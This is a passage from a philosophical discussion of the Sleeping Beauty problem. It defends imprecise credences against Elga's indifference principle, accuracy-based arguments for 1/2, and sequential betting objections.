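Ackermans's lucid dream case is more useful to him. While she dreams, Beauty sees no connection between the coin and the day, so she gives Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday equal credence, and they stay equal after she wakes. The case also meets Bovens and Ferreira's demand about protocols. As Ackermans points out, Beauty learns that she is awake if and only if she is awake, so updating on having learned it gives the same result as updating on the fact itself. Earlier, in *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) named the steps from the dream to 1/3: conditionalisation, the principle of indifference and the principal principle, on which people should match their credences to known chances. Singer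 can accept all of them except indifference.

Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, tells a story closer to Bovens's. Someone wakes with no idea where she is or what day it is, and finds three trustworthy cards. On them is written that it is Monday or Tuesday, that someone has flipped a fair coin, and that she does not wake on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. Russell reads the last card as denying only that the coin landed heads, it is Tuesday and she woke today are all true together. On this reading, it excludes only the combination that Singer's calculation removes. Russell gives the four combinations of coin result and day 1/4 each at the start, because that is how people conventionally read such puzzles, and arrives at 1/3 for heads. If the probability of Monday is left open, the same reasoning gives Singer's interval.

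But Elga's Beauty knows the whole schedule, which is more than the reader learns from the last card. Bernhard Salow suggested to Russell that this stronger information might support 1/2. Treating all three schedules as equally likely has this effect, since it gives each combination 1/4 at the start and heads 1/2 at the end. Russell doubts that such starting credences are well motivated but leaves the idea open. A halfer could fairly reply that equal credence in three unknown schedules is a natural starting point.

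Another of Russell's examples avoids the difficulty. A bystander who knows the schedule stays awake on both days but, like Beauty, has lost track of which day it is. When he sees her wake, he can rule out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, so he has evidence against heads. Beauty learns the same fact by waking, and Russell argues that it should count as evidence against heads for her too. Unlike the bystander, she could never have learned the opposite, since she would have been asleep, but Russell replies that evidence can be one-sided in this way. Suppose a man asks a friend to wake him tonight only if he is popular. If he finds himself awake, he has evidence that he is popular, even though sleeping through the night would not have given him evidence that he isn't.

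Russell also raises a problem that neither the cards nor the bystander can remove. On Monday, Beauty remembers the briefing from the day before, and her memory is working normally. If her evidence includes what she really remembers, and not just what she seems to remember, she may be able to tell that it is Monday, in which case her credence in heads should be exactly 1/2. On Tuesday she would only seem to remember that yesterday was Sunday, so she could still be unsure of the day. Her evidence would then differ between the two wakings even though they felt the same. Lewis ruled this out by stipulating that her evidence is the same at both wakings, and Russell does not decide the matter. Singer's interval applies on Monday only if knowing about the drug is enough to stop her relying on her memory before anyone has given her the drug.

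## Should Beauty narrow the interval to one number?

Singer's interval comes from a single unknown, p, which is both Beauty's credence in Monday before she learned the rules and her later credence in Monday supposing the coin landed tails. Her credence in heads when she wakes is p/(1 + p). So anyone who accepts that her credence in heads should be 1/2 given that it is Monday, and who still wants one number when she wakes, has to say what p should be.

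Elga's restricted indifference principle sets p at 1/2, which narrows the interval to the thirder's answer of 1/3. Singer expects opponents to use the principle this way and offers a new objection to it.

### The dispute over indifference

Elga defended the principle in a 2004 paper, *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*. In the paper's example, a villain named Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him, and that the duplicate's captors will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should be unsure whether he is the duplicate, and so should surrender.

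In the argument behind this, researchers make a perfect duplicate of a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes remembers going to bed as Al. Elga holds that whoever wakes should have a credence of 10 percent in heads, since he knows that this was the chance and has learned nothing about the coin by waking.

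Now suppose that the researchers wake both men however the coin lands. Let a be the credence that one of them has in being Al. The coin has no bearing on which man he is, so his credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads is 0.1a, and his credence that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.9(1 − a). If he learned that one of these two possibilities was true, he would know exactly what the man in the first case knows. His credence in heads would be:

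0.1a ÷ (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This equals 0.1 only if a is 1/2. Elga concludes that each man should think it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate.

A defender of Singer has to deny that credence in heads stays at 10 percent in the first case. If a could be anything from 0 to 1, that credence could be too, even though everyone knows the chance of heads. This is hard to accept, but Singer already says something similar about Beauty and her fair coin. The premise that the credence stays at 10 percent is also close to Lewis's premise against Elga, that waking tells Beauty nothing about the coin. Elga can answer that exactly one man wakes in his example however the coin lands, whereas Beauty wakes more often after tails.

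Brian Weatherson replied in 2005 that the principle confuses risk, where the odds are known, with uncertainty, where they aren't. Someone who can't tell where he is has no odds to go on, so treating him as if he knew a fair coin had decided his location credits him with information he lacks. Joyce makes the same objection about the factory coin, and Weatherson's version applies it to places and times.

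The principle also has trouble with infinitely many wakings. Suppose that tails meant waking Beauty every day for ever. Her credences in each of these wakings would have to be equal and add up to her credence in tails. But if each is 0, they add up to 0, and if each is above 0, they add up to more than 1. Weatherson (2013), in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*, credits Jacob Ross with showing that the standard arguments for 1/3 lead to such conflicts. Weatherson developed a new argument for 1/3 that does not generalise in the same way, so the difficulty is more a problem for the standard arguments than for 1/3 itself. A defender of indifference could also limit the principle to finite cases, which would still cover Beauty's.

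### Other routes to a single number

Part of the lucid dream argument works without Elga's principle. Without assuming anything about how likely Monday seems during the dream, Ackermans can show that Beauty's credence in heads should be below 1/2 when she wakes. That rules out the halfers' answer but leaves every other value in Singer's interval. To reach 1/3, the argument also assumes that Monday and Tuesday seem equally likely in the dream, and Singer would have to reject that assumption. Ackermans supports it by appealing to symmetry and to Elga's principle, so someone who accepts neither has no reason to go beyond "less than 1/2".

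Russell explicitly avoids a general indifference principle. He treats the equal starting credences in his story of the cards as only a convention for reading puzzles. When a puzzle puts a prize behind one of three doors, we take the doors to be equally likely unless we are told otherwise. In real life we might know something about the host, and Russell warns against assuming that real evidence always supports equal probabilities. If he is right, Singer has answered a different question from the one usually posed. Singer could reply that the convention supplies a missing fact about how someone chose the door, but that nobody chooses Beauty's day, since we are already told that both wakings happen after tails.

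The value at the top of the interval has also been defended. Patrick Hawley argued in 2013 that Beauty should wake with credence 1/2 in heads and be certain that it is Monday, which makes p equal to 1. On Sunday she is sure that it will be Monday when she next wakes, and on this view she should keep that belief when she does. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, agrees that the ordinary rules for updating over time lead to this result. He rejects it because, after tails, she would also wake on Tuesday wrongly certain that it is Monday.

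Schwarz grants that Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3 but denies that her credence should match it. His argument about the evidence assumes that p, the probability that it is Monday if the coin landed tails, is exactly 1/2, and Singer would reject that value. Schwarz then argues that a rational person's beliefs also depend on what she believed before, which is why his rule has Beauty judge the accuracy of her waking credence from the standpoint of Sunday.

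One common way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If Beauty wakes with credence h in heads, her error is (1 − h)² at the one waking after heads and h² at each of the two wakings after tails. Schwarz averages the two tails wakings, so the expected error is:

½(1 − h)² + ½h².

This is smallest when h is 1/2. If she added the two errors instead of averaging them, the second term would be h², and the total would be smallest when h is 1/3. Halfers and thirders are therefore disagreeing about whether to average the errors or add them.

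Schwarz defends averaging with a case in which a machine will copy Fred to one moon if a fair coin lands heads and to two moons if it lands tails. Under adding, each copy would wake with credence 2/3 in tails, though he has learned nothing unexpected. Adding would also mean that anyone who took seriously a physical theory on which people constantly split would grow more confident in it every day without new evidence.

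Singer would have to reject the premise that Beauty's Sunday credence constrains her beyond what her present evidence supports, because his argument is entirely about what that evidence warrants. He can add that Schwarz compares only plans that lead to a single probability function, so the calculation does not show whether an interval would be worse.

Ackermans, who found that the rule's answer changes with the drug's schedule, also gives a more extreme example in which tails brings a million wakings, and Beauty learns the day immediately at all of them except Monday's and Tuesday's. The average gives those two wakings hardly any weight, so when she wakes without knowing the day, the rule makes her almost certain of heads. Ackermans fixes this by averaging only over wakings that she cannot tell apart. The revised rule gives 1/2 in each published description of the experiment. But if Beauty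 also cares how accurate she will be after the researchers tell her it is Monday, the squared-error measure gives about 0.42. So an accuracy argument can pick out one number only after someone has decided which of her later credences matter and how much.

### Holding one number without knowing which

Trpin accepts Singer's set but reads it as a list of the precise credences Beauty is permitted to have. She may have a credence of 1/3, 1/2, or any other number in the interval, but only one at a time. He thinks the purpose of a credence is to put a person in a position to reach well-supported credences when she learns more, and that nothing in Beauty's evidence calls for a credence with many values.

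A defender of Singer can answer that an interval is a single attitude, just as a divided committee can have a single position. The interval also serves Trpin's purpose, since it narrows to exactly 1/2 if Beauty learns that it is Monday. Trpin's permission to pick one number looks worse if Beauty learns instead that the coin landed tails. If she had picked 1/10 for heads, she would then be about 89 percent confident that it is Tuesday. If she had picked 49/100, she would be about 96 percent confident that it is Monday. Trpin has to count both opinions as rational, though Beauty has no evidence about the day.

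Carr, who offers a more serious alternative, first turns the charge of arbitrariness against imprecise credences. If no precise credence is justified in some case, she asks, why would the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 be justified rather than the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001? Singer largely avoids this problem because his endpoints come from leaving p completely open. He would face it if Beauty had a slight clue, such as hunger, that ruled out some values of p without settling exactly which ones.

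A natural remedy is to weight the functions in her representor, giving less weight to those that fit the evidence badly. Carr argues that this undermines the case for imprecise credences. The weights would play the same role as Beauty's ordinary credences about which probability function her evidence supports, so the set would be unnecessary. She could instead have a precise credence in heads and be uncertain whether it is the right one.

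Equal weights would not be neutral here. If Beauty spreads her weight evenly over the values of p before she learns the rules, her average credence in Monday is 1/2 and her credence in heads ends up at 1/3. If she spreads it evenly over the values her credence in heads can take afterwards, from 0 to 1/2, the average is 1/4. Carr does not recommend equal weights, and she deliberately doesn't say which precise credence is rational when the evidence is unclear, because she thinks one should suspend judgement about that.

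She uses an example about a promise to answer the claim that unclear evidence demands an unclear credence. Suppose she has promised someone £100 if he wears neon yellow trousers to his lecture, and he turns up in borderline neon yellow trousers. It may be indeterminate whether she owes him the money, but it doesn't follow that she must pay in some indeterminate way. Likewise, it may be indeterminate which precise credence Beauty should have, but that doesn't mean she should have an imprecise one.

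This is a good objection to a step Singer needs, from incomplete evidence to an imprecise credence. The best answer to it is that Carr gives Beauty advice she can't follow. Beauty must have a precise credence, can't find a reason for any particular number, and will reason and bet using whichever one she happens to have. An interval at least lets her avoid being more precise than her evidence supports. Carr can reply that rational people are often unsure whether they are being rational, and that a credence near the middle already counts as withholding judgement about the coin.

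### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Betting may seem to favour precise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise ones, because otherwise they could reasonably turn down free money. His example needs a credence that extends on both sides of 1/2, so the stakes have to change to fit Beauty. Suppose that a bookmaker offers her these bets one after the other during the same waking, and that she knows both are coming:

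- Bet A loses $30 if the coin landed heads and wins $15 if it landed tails.
- Bet B wins $35 if it landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails.

Together they win $5 either way. The table shows what each is worth on average for several values in her interval.

| Credence in heads | Bet A | Bet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15 | −$10 | $5 |
| 1/5 | $6 | −$1 | $5 |
| 1/4 | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
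| 1/3 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| 1/2 | −$7.50 | $12.50 | $5 |

Bet A looks bad on values above 1/3, and Bet B looks bad on values below 2/9. A permissive rule allows any choice that is best according to at least one function in her representor, so it lets her refuse Bet A and then Bet B. She would then get nothing when she could have had $5 for certain.

The bookmaker has to make the offers at every waking, because Beauty could work out the day if they came only on Monday. If she takes both bets each time, she wins $5 in total after heads and $10 after tails, so refusing them all is still a mistake. If Beauty is an evidential decision theorist and so counts the tails results twice, Bet A is favourable for every value below 1/2 and breaks even at 1/2. The example then needs slightly larger stakes. If Bet A loses $40 on heads and Bet B wins $45, each bet is again unfavourable on part of the interval.

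Singer could give up the permissive rule, but Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, explains why the obvious replacements are unattractive. Under a rule that allows only choices that every function favours, Beauty could neither take nor refuse Bet A. A rule requiring her to pick one function and act on it would make her behave as if she had a precise credence, so there would be little point in having an interval.

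She could also judge the two choices together. No function in her representor recommends refusing both bets, so a rule about sequences can forbid that combination while allowing each refusal on its own. Elga objects that such a rule treats like cases differently. If Beauty has refused Bet A and now considers Bet B, the rule requires her to accept. It doesn't require this of someone with the same credences, evidence and stakes who was never offered Bet A. Beauty's earlier refusal cost her nothing, so it is unclear why it should matter now.

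Roberts thinks this objection succeeds if Beauty's credence really is an interval, but not if it is vague. On the vague reading, some number is her credence, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate where a colour begins. If she refuses both bets, she has definitely made at least one mistake. Refusing Bet A was a mistake if her credence is near 0, refusing Bet B was a mistake if it is near 1/2, and both were mistakes if it is 1/4. Her earlier choice does not change what she should do about Bet B, because that was indeterminate all along. The drawback for Singer is that this reading brings him close to Carr, who also thinks it can be indeterminate which precise credence a person should have.

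Under another possible rule, Beauty chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest. If she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too, since its worst expected value is −$10. If she takes Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees her $5, while taking Bet A alone could have an expected value as low as −$7.50. If she thinks ahead, she therefore takes both. Carr mentions that this rule escapes Elga's argument but sometimes requires people to turn down free information, which also seems irrational.

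In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele also argue that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes the principle about sequential choice on which Elga relies. Elga's argument does show that Singer needs to explain how Beauty should act. But it tests her credence together with a permissive rule for using it, and Singer can reject that rule while keeping his claim about what Beauty's evidence supports.

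Precise credences don't protect Beauty from every bad combination of bets either. Schwarz describes a pair that costs a thirder a dollar. On Sunday she accepts a deal that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. After she wakes, she accepts another that costs $9 on heads and pays $6 on tails. To avoid revealing the day, the bookmaker offers the second deal at every waking and settles it once, only if she accepts each time. If Beauty expects to accept at any other waking, the second deal looks good at any credence in heads below 2/5, so a thirder accepts it, while the permissive rule lets Singer's Beauty accept or refuse. A thirder can blame her loss on the shift in her credence between Sunday and waking. Singer's Beauty can't explain refusing Bets A and B this way, because she hears about both within a few minutes, with her memory working normally.
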